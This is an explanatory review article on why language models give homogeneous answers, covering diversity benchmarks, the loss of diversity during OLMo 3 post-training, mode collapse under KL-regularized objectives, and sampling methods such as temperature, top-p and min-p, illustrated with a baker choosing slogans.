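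The number at the end of a Llama or Gemma model's name is its parameter count in billions. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models in a family often give fewer distinct answers than smaller ones. The three Gemma models fit this pattern, at 5.66, 3.25 and 3.03 from smallest to largest. OpenAI's two models show the reverse, with 2.65 for GPT-4o mini and 2.88 for the larger GPT-4o.

More distinct answers aren't always more useful. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers but had a lower utility score than GPT-4o, which gave fewer than half as many. A baker who got seven different slogans from Llama might find most of them no good.

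Eight people answered the 100 requests that the team had written, and their answers were more diverse than those of most of the models. The eight were the paper's authors, who all worked or studied at the same institution, so Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an approximate lower bound on human diversity. But the eight also knew what the benchmark was for, which may have pushed them toward unusual answers. The comparison is good evidence that most of these models vary less than a small group of people does, but weak evidence of how large the gap is for the general public.

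### Some requests get more variety than others

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked their 15 models for metaphors about eleven other topics. Claude Fable 5 grouped 100 answers per topic by core idea, and the team calculated the effective number of ideas, counting only those that at least ten answers shared. It was 1.57 for change, 1.63 for time, 2.95 for travel, 3.31 for love and 4.90 for nature. Time had the second-lowest number of the twelve topics, so it makes the models look narrower than they usually are. Leaving out the rarer ideas probably makes the numbers too low for every topic.

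Users sometimes want the same answer every time. If the baker asks how many grams of flour are in a cup, ten matching answers are better than ten different ones. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that researchers should measure diversity differently for each kind of task and try to increase it only where users benefit. The paper gives each category of task its own definition of diversity, which language models then use to judge answers. These judgments had a rank correlation of 0.93 with human annotations, compared with 0.81 for embeddings and 0.67 for measures of vocabulary.

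The 79 percent figure from Jiang and colleagues is an average over many kinds of request, including some where repetition does the user no harm. Someone who asks a model to "Explain computational irreducibility like I'm 5", one of their examples of an open-ended request, may be happy to get much the same explanation every time. The average is therefore a poor guide to what the baker will get when she asks for slogans, and she would do better to draw 50 and sort them herself.

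### Asking models from different developers

The baker could also put the same request to several chatbots. Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, scored 0.81. Both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models, both from Alibaba, produced an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

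In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers to a request, picked the 50 most similar to one another and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own distinctive way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if the answers gave no clue to which model wrote them, the 50 would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but it is hard to say whether it is high, because nobody has worked out what the number would be for 25 people or for 25 models that really do think differently.

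Schaeffer and colleagues report the average dissimilarity of answers within each model and across the whole pool, and the similarity between models follows from those two figures. Averaged over the twelve topics, two answers from different models have a cosine similarity of about 0.65, compared with 0.805 for two answers from the same model. Mixing models therefore seems to add a good deal of variety.

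Some of that variety is only in the presentation. For metaphors about time, the similarity between models is about 0.69, which is low given that four out of five answers mention a river. Embeddings also reflect length, style and whether the answer is a list, and models differ in all of these. Slogans from three chatbots will probably look more varied than three slogans from one chatbot, but the baker should still check whether they give customers different reasons to buy.

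The newest models in these counts are Claude Opus 4.6 and the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since. Żatuchin's lottery test included later systems, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, and found strong concentration, but choosing numbers is very different from writing slogans. Schaeffer and colleagues' average of 0.805 is about as high as Jiang and colleagues' figure, though it came from a mostly newer set of models. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different requests, but it gives no sign that the newer models repeat themselves less.

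## Where post-training removes options

These counts all describe finished assistants. To find out when a model loses its variety, researchers need copies from every stage of training, and most developers release only the last one. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the intermediate versions of OLMo 3 and its training data, so several 2026 studies use OLMo 3 to trace the loss. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human feedback makes answers less varied, both for a single request and across different requests.

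### The three stages

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with sample answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. The model picks up the habits of whoever wrote the samples, including ones nobody meant to teach.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, with one answer in each pair marked as better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to its starting version.

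In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring function rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For OLMo 3, the scores come largely from checks that a program can run, such as whether a math answer is right.

### Thirteen versions of one model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras, compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. One is the base model. Three are successive stages of the Think line, whose models write out their reasoning before they answer. Three more are stages of the Instruct line, whose models answer directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, come from applying reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

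Think and Instruct go through the same three stages with different data. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated the 2.3 million samples for Think's fine-tuning. The 2.2 million samples for Instruct came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

Each version answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The 15 tasks included summaries, math, programming, stories and questions about contested values, most with 500 prompts. The researchers removed the written-out reasoning, then calculated the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between answers to the same prompt. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

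| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

The Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished models, out of a possible 16. On stories it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. That 2.6 may mostly reflect small differences spread over all 16 stories rather than two or three kinds of story. A finished model's stories have an average cosine similarity of 0.80, and 16 stories with exactly that similarity between every pair would score 2.7.

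Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model, so its 38 percent loss is a net figure. The first round of fine-tuning removed 62 percent, and the second, on broader data, restored 24 points. DPO then removed nearly all of what the second round had restored.

RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it changed so little from the base model. When GPT-4.1 mini compared stories, it chose RL-Zero's over the base model's about half the time, but it chose those from the finished Think and Instruct models more than 97 percent of the time. On grade-school math, the RL-Zero models got 50 to 61 percent of answers right on the first try, compared with 93 percent for Think.

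The loss also occurs in larger models. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model finish human-written stories from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and a free publishing website. They measured how unevenly a story moves between topics, since people tend to dwell on one subject and then jump. On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's continuations were 8 percent less uneven than the originals. The gap was 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning and grew further in later stages, although the move to supervised fine-tuning also changed how the models received the text. By the final stage, differences in style between the continuations for the three sources had shrunk by more than 90 percent. People who want a literary slogan may therefore get much the same options as people who want a chatty one.

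### More varied words, less varied meaning

Karouzos and colleagues also counted distinct sequences of one to five tokens, adjusted for length. On stories, this score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the average cosine distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished models vary their words and phrasing but say nearly the same thing.

The two scores can move in opposite directions because any rewording can raise a word count, even if the message stays the same. The base model's low word score is probably also due to repetition. At low temperatures, base models often get stuck repeating a phrase within one text, which lowers the count of distinct sequences without making the stories more similar in meaning.

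This makes word-based scores a poor check on post-training. A developer who tracked only distinct phrases would conclude that OLMo 3's stories had become more varied.

### Which of the lost options were any good

Some of the variety in a base model's answers is mistakes, and someone choosing among the answers loses nothing when training removes them. For the six of 15 tasks whose answers a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues calculated diversity over all 16 answers and again over only the correct ones. The last column below is the drop in diversity among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers, calculated from the paper's figures for the base model and the finished Instruct model.

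| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Share of loss among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
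| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all the lost variety was in wrong programs on HumanEval and in acceptable answers on IFEval, where a typical prompt asks for a text that obeys certain rules. The paper's text gives somewhat different shares for acceptable answers: 83 percent for IFEval, 57 to 64 for math, 38 for MBPP and under 10 for HumanEval. The MBPP figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's table, which gives 62 percent for Instruct and 65 for Think.

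The comparison is also biased because it covers only problems that a model answered correctly at least twice. The base model seldom solves a HumanEval problem, so its correct answers probably come from the easiest ones, which have fewer correct solutions.

Slogans have no answer key, so nobody can split them this way. Of the six benchmarks, IFEval seems closest to slogan writing because it allows many good answers, and its results suggest that most of the lost slogans would have been usable.

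But a post-trained model can give a person more to choose from than its base model does. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measures diversity only among outputs that pass a quality threshold. Models trained on preferences, especially with reinforcement learning, scored higher on this measure than base models or models with supervised fine-tuning alone. They scored higher because they produced many more good outputs, not because those outputs were more varied.

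### What voting gains from variety

Majority voting, a common way to use repeated draws, returns the most frequent of a model's answers to a question. With 16 answers per question on grade-school math, it raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent and the RL-Zero models' by 22 to 26 points. It raised Think's accuracy by only 0.4 points, because Think's 16 answers were nearly identical.

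Voting helps only when a model's mistakes are scattered. If a model has a 56 percent chance of solving each problem and gives a different wrong answer each time it fails, voting will almost always pick the right answer. If it always solves the same 56 percent of problems and always fails the rest in the same way, voting gains nothing. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the gains to variety among correct answers, citing an example from algebra. RL-Zero-Math and a version of Think with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49 percent of the time, but RL-Zero-Math had twice the diversity among correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while Think gained 7. That fits their explanation, but a model with more varied correct answers may also have more scattered errors, which could explain the larger gain instead.

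Voting improved the base model's accuracy a lot, but it still scored below a single answer from Think. A person who can recognize a correct answer does better than a vote. Each version had at least one right answer among its 16 on 94 to 97 percent of the grade-school problems, so the base model's set would be about as useful to that person as Think's.

Voting can also lower accuracy. It did so for every model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

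### Switching off the reasoning

The Think models might give uniform answers because they reason their way to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, which makes the model answer without reasoning first. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task, and conclude that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights, not the format of its replies.

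Their own tables show exceptions. On three summarization tasks, diversity rose a good deal when the finished Think model skipped its reasoning.

| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

The Vendi Score also rose on all three. On the Reddit posts, switching off reasoning closed more than four-fifths of the gap to the base model. But the summaries got worse. The share that a model judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 38 to 13 percent on Reddit posts and from 98 to 50 percent on CNN/DailyMail. Some of the recovered variety may therefore just be bad summaries. On the other 12 tasks, diversity changed little or fell, apart from a small rise on stories and IFEval. The conclusion therefore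 holds for most tasks but not all. Researchers dispute whether other changes to a request can recover the loss, and these results don't settle the question.

### Narrow sources of examples

The loss has three common explanations, which involve different stages. One is that the sample answers used for supervised fine-tuning come from too few writers. A model that imitates two writers can't be much more varied than the two together.

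The Think line fits this well, since it lost 62 percent of its diversity while learning from two models. After fine-tuning, Instruct, which had more sources, was more diverse than Think on 13 of the 15 tasks. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes the loss of diversity to fine-tuning, arguing that fine-tuning data varies much less than the web text a base model learns from, so training on it pulls the model toward a narrow range. In its tests on stories that begin "Once upon a time", instruction-tuned models were less diverse than base models under every prompting method, and larger models lost more diversity in most cases.

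However, the number of teachers was never the only difference in these studies. Instruct's data also differed from Think's in format and content, and its fine-tuning started from a different model. Both lines also ended with nearly the same share of their original diversity, 38 and 34 percent. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data influences when and how abruptly a model loses diversity, but not how much remains at the end.

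The narrowness of the data also doesn't explain which answers survive. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's training data for the source of the lighthouse stories. They identified 11 words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", and found at least one of them in 88 percent of the stories that current models write. Only 3.8 percent of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contain any of these words. The share is 3.0 percent in the supervised data, 8.0 percent in the preferred answers for DPO and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data. The later stages could have amplified a small signal, but the study shows only that these words are more common there. Many of the other training stories were fan fiction or had adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but haven't tested, that training steers models away from those and toward the few safe stories that remain.

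### Objectives that concentrate on one answer

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, studied what a model would do if training solved this problem perfectly. For the most common form of the penalty, the probability of an answer y at the optimum is proportional to

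(starting probability of y) × e^(reward of y / β)

Suppose a base model can write only three slogans, about freshness, the family and price, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The table shows what happens if the freshness slogan earns a reward 0.1 higher than the others.

| Case | Freshness | Family | Price | Effective number (order 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.45 |
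| Equal rewards, any β | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.45 |
| Freshness earns 0.1 more, β = 0.1 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.83 |
| Freshness earns 0.1 more, β = 0.05 | 92% | 6% | 2% | 1.39 |
| Freshness earns 0.1 more, β = 0.01 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 1.00 |

When β is small, a small difference in reward produces a very large difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer about 10^43 times more probable than another that was equally probable before training. More computing power or better data wouldn't help, because the collapsed model is the correct solution to the training objective.

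When all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps their relative probabilities from the starting model. An unlikely correct answer therefore doesn't catch up with a likely one or fall further behind. If OLMo 3's training rewarded every correct math answer equally, this formula can't explain why those answers became more alike.

OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also has no KL penalty, so the formula applies to that stage only indirectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this case, arguing that maximizing the average reward itself makes a model concentrate on a few outcomes and that a KL penalty only counteracts this. If one outcome scores even slightly higher than the others, the average reward is highest when the model always produces that outcome.

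The OLMo 3 results only partly support this. On grade-school math, where the reward directly checks the answer, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's diversity by 37 percent of the base model's level. But it slightly raised Think's average diversity, and the six RL-Zero models kept 93 percent of theirs. The kind of reward made some difference on programming tasks, where the version trained with code rewards kept 90 percent of its diversity and the version trained with general rewards kept all of it. Training may have stopped long before reaching the collapsed optimum.

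DPO aims at the same kind of optimum as the penalized objective, so the formula applies to it more directly. DPO removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little left to lose because its preferred and rejected answers were already very similar.

### Ratings that favor the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from NoveltyBench's, attributes the problem to the ratings. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may score a typical answer higher than an unusual one that is just as good. The paper calls this typicality bias and models the reward as the answer's true value plus α times the logarithm of its probability under a base model, where α is the strength of the bias.

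To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that were rated equally correct, and checked whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, with an α of 0.57 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 for GLM 4.5.

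Putting this reward into the formula above raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. If several answers are equally good, a reward for quality favors none of them, but any positive α still sharpens the distribution toward the one that was already most likely. With a power of 2, the three slogans go from 60, 30 and 10 percent to 78, 20 and 2 percent. With a power of 3, the freshness slogan rises to 89 percent and the price slogan falls to 0.4 percent.

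The estimate may overstate the bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one is likely to be more helpful and more probable under a base model. In that case α partly measures a real difference in quality. The team also measured probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text, so we can't infer the power for a real model from an α of 0.57.

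Typicality bias can't be the main cause of OLMo 3's loss of diversity. The Think model lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, which involves no ratings, and a program checks the answers in much of its reinforcement learning. A GPT model judged some of the DPO pairs used to train Instruct. That judge may favor typical text, as human raters do, which could account for part of Instruct's 23-point loss. The teacher models could also have passed on narrowness they acquired from human ratings in their own training, but these experiments can't show that.

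Typicality also doesn't easily explain the lighthouse stories. If post-training drew models toward what a base model finds likely, the stories should favor names that are common in web fiction. But "Elias" appears about 2,400 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with about 4 times per million in the fiction OLMo 3 learned from before post-training. This is evidence against the theory but doesn't refute it, because a base model's probability for a whole story isn't the same as the frequency of one name in it.

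### Training that tries to keep the options

If the objective is at fault, changing the rewards should help. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, a method that changes the reward of every answer above a quality threshold. It takes the most probable good answer as an anchor, and gives each other good answer the anchor's reward plus β times the logarithm of the ratio between the anchor's probability and its own. An answer with a third of the anchor's probability gets an extra β × ln 3. At the optimum, that bonus triples its probability relative to the anchor's, so the two become equally probable. The three bakery slogans would each have a one-third chance. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA gave better and more varied results for language models and for models that design molecules.

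*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. The trained model then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so two equally good slogans would come up equally often. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calculates the distribution that the rewards imply for a group of sampled answers and trains the model to match it.

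Other researchers change the data. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) sample answers from a base model and its finished version, and have the finished model rewrite the base model's answers. They discard answers that are unsafe or don't follow the instructions, then build DPO pairs in which the preferred answer adds something different. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* adds descriptive labels to the documents in pretraining. Later training is meant to preserve the model's range of labels while teaching it to follow instructions.

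These methods can still miss the differences that a reader cares about. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) looked at two features of stories, the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls) and the type of opening. Variety in both collapsed even in models trained to preserve diversity. Developers had judged such training by word-based and embedding-based scores, which can rise while every story still opens the same way and follows the same arc. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that the ratings contain unstated preferences for certain patterns, which the model exploits and training amplifies. So a model advertised as producing diverse outputs may still give the baker eight slogans with the same reason to buy, unless its developer measured variety in reasons to buy.

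## Changing sampling settings and the number of draws

A model's developer controls how it is trained, but people who run an open model or pay for API access can usually change how the software samples from the model's probabilities, and anyone can draw more samples. These steps don't change the model, so they can only bring out options that already have some probability.

### What temperature, top-p and min-p do

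At temperature T, the software raises each possible next token's probability to the power 1/T, then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while at 2 the software takes their square roots before dividing. If one token has a probability of 92 percent and another 2 percent, the first is 46 times as likely at a temperature of 1 but only about 7 times as likely at 2.

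Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order of probability until their total is at least p. It then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Jiang and colleagues used a p of 0.9 in their main experiments.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which sets the cutoff relative to the most likely token. Min-p multiplies that token's probability by a base threshold, usually 0.05 to 0.1, and discards every token whose probability is below the result. The cutoff is higher when the model is more confident, so fewer tokens remain. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence about rainbows ends with "dispersion of" and the model gives "light" a 98 percent probability. A temperature of 3 lowers that to 34 percent. From there, top-p raises it only to 38 percent, while min-p raises it to 81 percent and leaves "sunlight" as the only alternative.

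### Eight draws at two temperatures

Suppose the first token of a slogan determines its message. The model opens with freshness 92 percent of the time, and with the family, the price, the ingredients or the opening hours 2 percent of the time each. A message with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of appearing at least once in n draws, and the sum of these chances over all messages is the expected number of different messages. In eight draws at a temperature of 1, each rare message has a 15 percent chance of appearing, so the baker can expect 1.60 different messages.

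| Setting | Freshness | Each rare message | Expected messages in 8 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 92% | 2% | 1.60 |
| Temperature 2 | 63% | 9% | 3.16 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Temperature 2, top-p 0.9 | 69% | 10% for three, 0% for one | 2.73 |
| Temperature 1, min-p 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Temperature 2, min-p 0.1 | 63% | 9% | 3.16 |

Doubling the temperature nearly doubles the number of messages. At a temperature of 1, both cutoffs remove every message except freshness. Top-p removes the others because freshness alone has more than 90 percent of the probability, and the other cutoff removes them because each is less than a tenth as likely as freshness. A baker who leaves top-p at 0.9 could draw a thousand slogans from this model without seeing one about price.

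The table assumes that the software applies the temperature before the cutoff. In that order, min-p with a base threshold of b at temperature T keeps every token whose original probability is at least b^T times that of the most likely token. With b = 0.1, that fraction is a tenth at a temperature of 1 and a hundredth at 2. If the software applies the cutoff first, it removes the rare messages before the temperature can make them more likely, and the baker gets one message at any temperature.

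### Why the wording changes more than the idea

A single token rarely determines a real slogan's message. Suppose a model has ten equally likely opening words, nine of which lead to a slogan about freshness and one to a slogan about the family. Changing the temperature has no effect because the words are already equally likely. Eight draws will contain 5.7 different opening words on average, but only 1.57 different messages. Freshness is more likely because more opening words lead to it, and raising the temperature only evens out the probabilities of those words.

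*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares texts that several models wrote in English and Czech at temperatures of 0 and 1. Vocabulary was at least as rich at 1 as at 0, except in DeepSeek's Czech texts. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked GPT-4o for new fitness products and sorted the answers along three dimensions. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of different combinations from 89 to 97, while people given the same task produced 209.

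Some models put so much probability on their first choice that raising the temperature barely changes even their wording. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) tests three models on word association, where the task is to reply to a given word with the first word that comes to mind. At a temperature of 2, Mistral gave an average of 33.8 different responses per word and Llama gave 27.5, while Qwen, the largest of the three, gave 2.6. People gave 38.4.

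Higher temperatures can even reduce variety in meaning. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* examines long conversations between models and reports that, for some model families, these varied unexpectedly little between runs at a temperature of 2. The paper's explanation is that once the text loses coherence, later replies can't develop a distinct line of thought.

### When randomness costs coherence

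Raising the temperature makes text less coherent because the vocabulary is so large. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the only sensible next token has a probability of 99.9 percent, and 10,000 senseless tokens split the other 0.1 percent equally. Each senseless token gains only a little probability as the temperature rises, but together they reach 18 percent at 1.5 and 76 percent at 2. If every step of a twenty-token slogan were like this, the slogan would contain no senseless tokens 98 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 2 percent of the time at 1.5.

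Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, measured how temperature affects the vocabulary of texts from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. Their main vocabulary score is roughly the number of words a text runs before too many of them are repeats. Human texts scored 95. The model scored 39 at a temperature of 0.7, 121 at 1.0, 685 at 1.1 and 7,081 at 1.2. The researchers describe the higher-temperature texts as nonsensical, yet a word-based diversity score would rank them as the most varied. Larger models may stay coherent at higher temperatures, but Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4o's output was often garbled at 2.0.

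Min-p should help here because it discards the example's senseless tokens at every temperature mentioned so far, whereas top-p at 0.9 would still pick a senseless token in about 9 percent of steps at a temperature of 1.5. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues found that min-p helped Mistral 7B on grade-school math at high temperature. With temperature alone, the model answered 30 percent of problems correctly at a temperature of 0.7 and none at 1.5. With min-p, it answered 18 percent correctly at 1.5.

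### The dispute over min-p

Min-p might let a user raise the temperature far enough to reach rarer ideas, if it keeps the text coherent. Jiang and colleagues tested this by rerunning their experiment on open-ended requests with a base threshold of 0.1 and a temperature of 2. Fewer pairs of answers than before had a similarity above 0.9, but 81 percent of pairs still exceeded 0.7 and 61.2 percent exceeded 0.8. They took this as evidence that models keep repeating themselves even with a sampling method meant to prevent it.

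Schaeffer and colleagues' different-idea pairs showed that some of that similarity comes from answering the same request. They also argue that min-p doesn't increase diversity in the first place, so its failure doesn't show whether other methods would.

Their evidence is an earlier paper with two of the same authors, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025), which reanalyzed the human ratings that the min-p team had collected and published. Participants had scored the quality and diversity of texts from min-p, top-p and plain sampling at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. The min-p paper left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data. It also based its claim of a consistent advantage for min-p on a single test that pooled all the settings, including a top-p setting of only 0.1, which the min-p team later replaced.

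The reanalysis ran twelve tests, one for each combination of score, temperature and rival method. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, two of which concerned diversity. After a correction for running twelve tests, only one result, on quality, remained significant. The min-p team then ran a new study with complete stories, a different rubric and the temperature applied before the cutoff. Min-p came out ahead only at settings where every method scored worse than at other settings, so a user who wants good and varied text would do better to choose a lower temperature.

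I think min-p has no demonstrated advantage, though saying it has no advantage would be a little too strong. The difference favored min-p in all twelve tests, and with 53 participants and a strict correction, a small benefit could easily go undetected. But a benefit that small wouldn't give a baker many more options, and the second study gives no reason to expect a larger one.

Min-p's rule also limits how much it could help rare ideas appear. At the settings Jiang and colleagues used, it discards any token less than a hundredth as likely as the most likely one. An opening with a probability of 0.5 percent would never appear if the most likely opening had a probability of 92 percent.

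Jiang and colleagues seem to have softened their conclusion in *Artificial Hivemind*. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a sentence saying that solutions "are needed at the model training level", but the current text describes training as one component of a broader approach and sampling methods as an important part of the solution.

### How the count levels off

The baker's other lever is the number of draws. The table applies the formula from the five-message example to longer runs.

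| Draws | Expected messages at temperature 1 | Expected messages at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.60 | 3.16 |
| 16 | 2.10 | 4.16 |
| 50 | 3.54 | 4.97 |
| 100 | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| 200 | 4.93 | 5.00 |

If an answer is unlikely to appear in a given number of draws, doubling the draws nearly doubles its chance of appearing. Once nearly every answer has appeared, further draws mostly repeat earlier ones. At a temperature of 2, the baker has almost every message after 50 draws, and the next 150 draws add 0.03 messages.

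*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows the same slowdown in real answers to 20 math problems that several models solved repeatedly. Together, the models had used 144 distinct strategies after one run, 167 after two and 177 after three. The set of problems is small, and the paper warns against using it to estimate where the count would stop.

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, tracked the count over many more draws and tried to raise the level at which it flattens. They used models that reason in writing before they answer. They inserted a short opening phrase in a language such as Hebrew to make the model reason in that language, and a second phrase to make it give the final answer in English. In mixed-language sampling, the model reasons in a different language on each draw.

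Their main comparison used 15 draws at a temperature of 0.6 and NoveltyBench's classifier. On that benchmark's 100 requests, Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 distinct answers out of 15 when it reasoned in English and 6.6 when the languages were mixed. On 100 requests from Jiang and colleagues, the count rose from 3.1 to 4.2. Reasoning in a single language other than English also helped on average. For one model, the best single language beat the mixture on both sets, though nobody would know in advance which language that was. GPT-4o mini rated the quality of answers only one or two points out of 100 lower after non-English reasoning.

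Xu and Zhang then went up to 200 draws with Qwen3-8B, picking from about 100 languages at random. Growth in the number of distinct answers slowed under every method, but the number leveled off much later with the mixture of languages than with any single language, and the mixture's lead kept widening. The formula predicts this if each language gives the model somewhat different probabilities, since an answer that is rare in one language may be common in another.

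Some of the flattening may come from the classifier's false matches, which become more likely as each new answer is compared with more earlier ones. If the classifier wrongly matched two different answers in 2 percent of comparisons, it would call a new hundredth answer a repeat 86 percent of the time. The same error affects both methods, so the mixture's lead is more trustworthy than the level at which either curve flattens.

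### Heat, a direct request or another language

Xu and Zhang also compared mixing languages with simpler methods on multiple-choice questions about everyday culture and about values. They used a score from 0 to 100 for how evenly 15 answers were spread over the countries or options. The table shows the average gain across their four models, compared with sampling in English at a temperature of 0.6.

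| Method | Gain on everyday culture | Gain on values |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised to 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Adding "Please try to provide a novel answer" | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Translating the question into 15 languages | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Reasoning in 15 languages | 6.9 | 16.8 |

Raising the temperature had the smallest effect, and adding a single sentence had roughly three times as much. Mixing languages worked best on average, although the direct request worked better for Qwen3-32B on the values questions.

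The test favors mixing more than a request for slogans would. The comparison doesn't cover high temperatures, since 1.0 is the ordinary setting. In a separate test on open-ended requests, English reasoning at 2.0 was about as diverse as the mixture at 1.0. Slogans can also be bad in ways that multiple-choice answers can't, and the score rewards any even spread of answers. A program that answered the values questions at random would score close to the maximum.

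### Draws that depend on one another

The methods so far make each draw independently, but others coordinate the draws. Sampling without replacement guarantees that the same text never comes up twice, but it can return two slogans that differ only by a comma. Arithmetic sampling, one of the methods that *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) surveys, spreads the draws over the model's distribution so that they don't cluster.

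Coordination of this kind helps most when the options are already fairly even. If a model is equally likely to produce any of eight messages, perfectly coordinated draws could put all eight on the menu, instead of the 5.25 expected from independent draws. Coordination does little for rare messages as long as each draw keeps the model's own probabilities. A message with a 2 percent chance per draw can then appear in at most 16 percent of eight-slogan menus, compared with 15 percent for independent draws. To include rare messages more often, a method has to make later draws favor messages that earlier draws missed.

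Diverse beam search uses a penalty to make the generated texts differ. Ordinary beam search builds several texts in parallel and keeps the partial texts with the highest probability. These tend to be near-copies because they soon share one opening, as *D5P4* (2026) explains. Diverse beam search divides the texts into groups. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a candidate token's score in each group is the logarithm of its probability, minus a constant λ for each time an earlier group has used that token.

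In the five-message example, the second group would abandon freshness only if λ were above 3.8, the natural logarithm of 46. A penalty that strong would also override grammar wherever the right word is 40 times as likely as the next most likely one. A weaker penalty might replace "Fresh" with "Baked" and leave the rest of the message unchanged, because it counts tokens rather than ideas. The guide lists lower quality and extra settings to tune as the method's drawbacks. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes beam search in general as a poor fit for open-ended writing such as stories.

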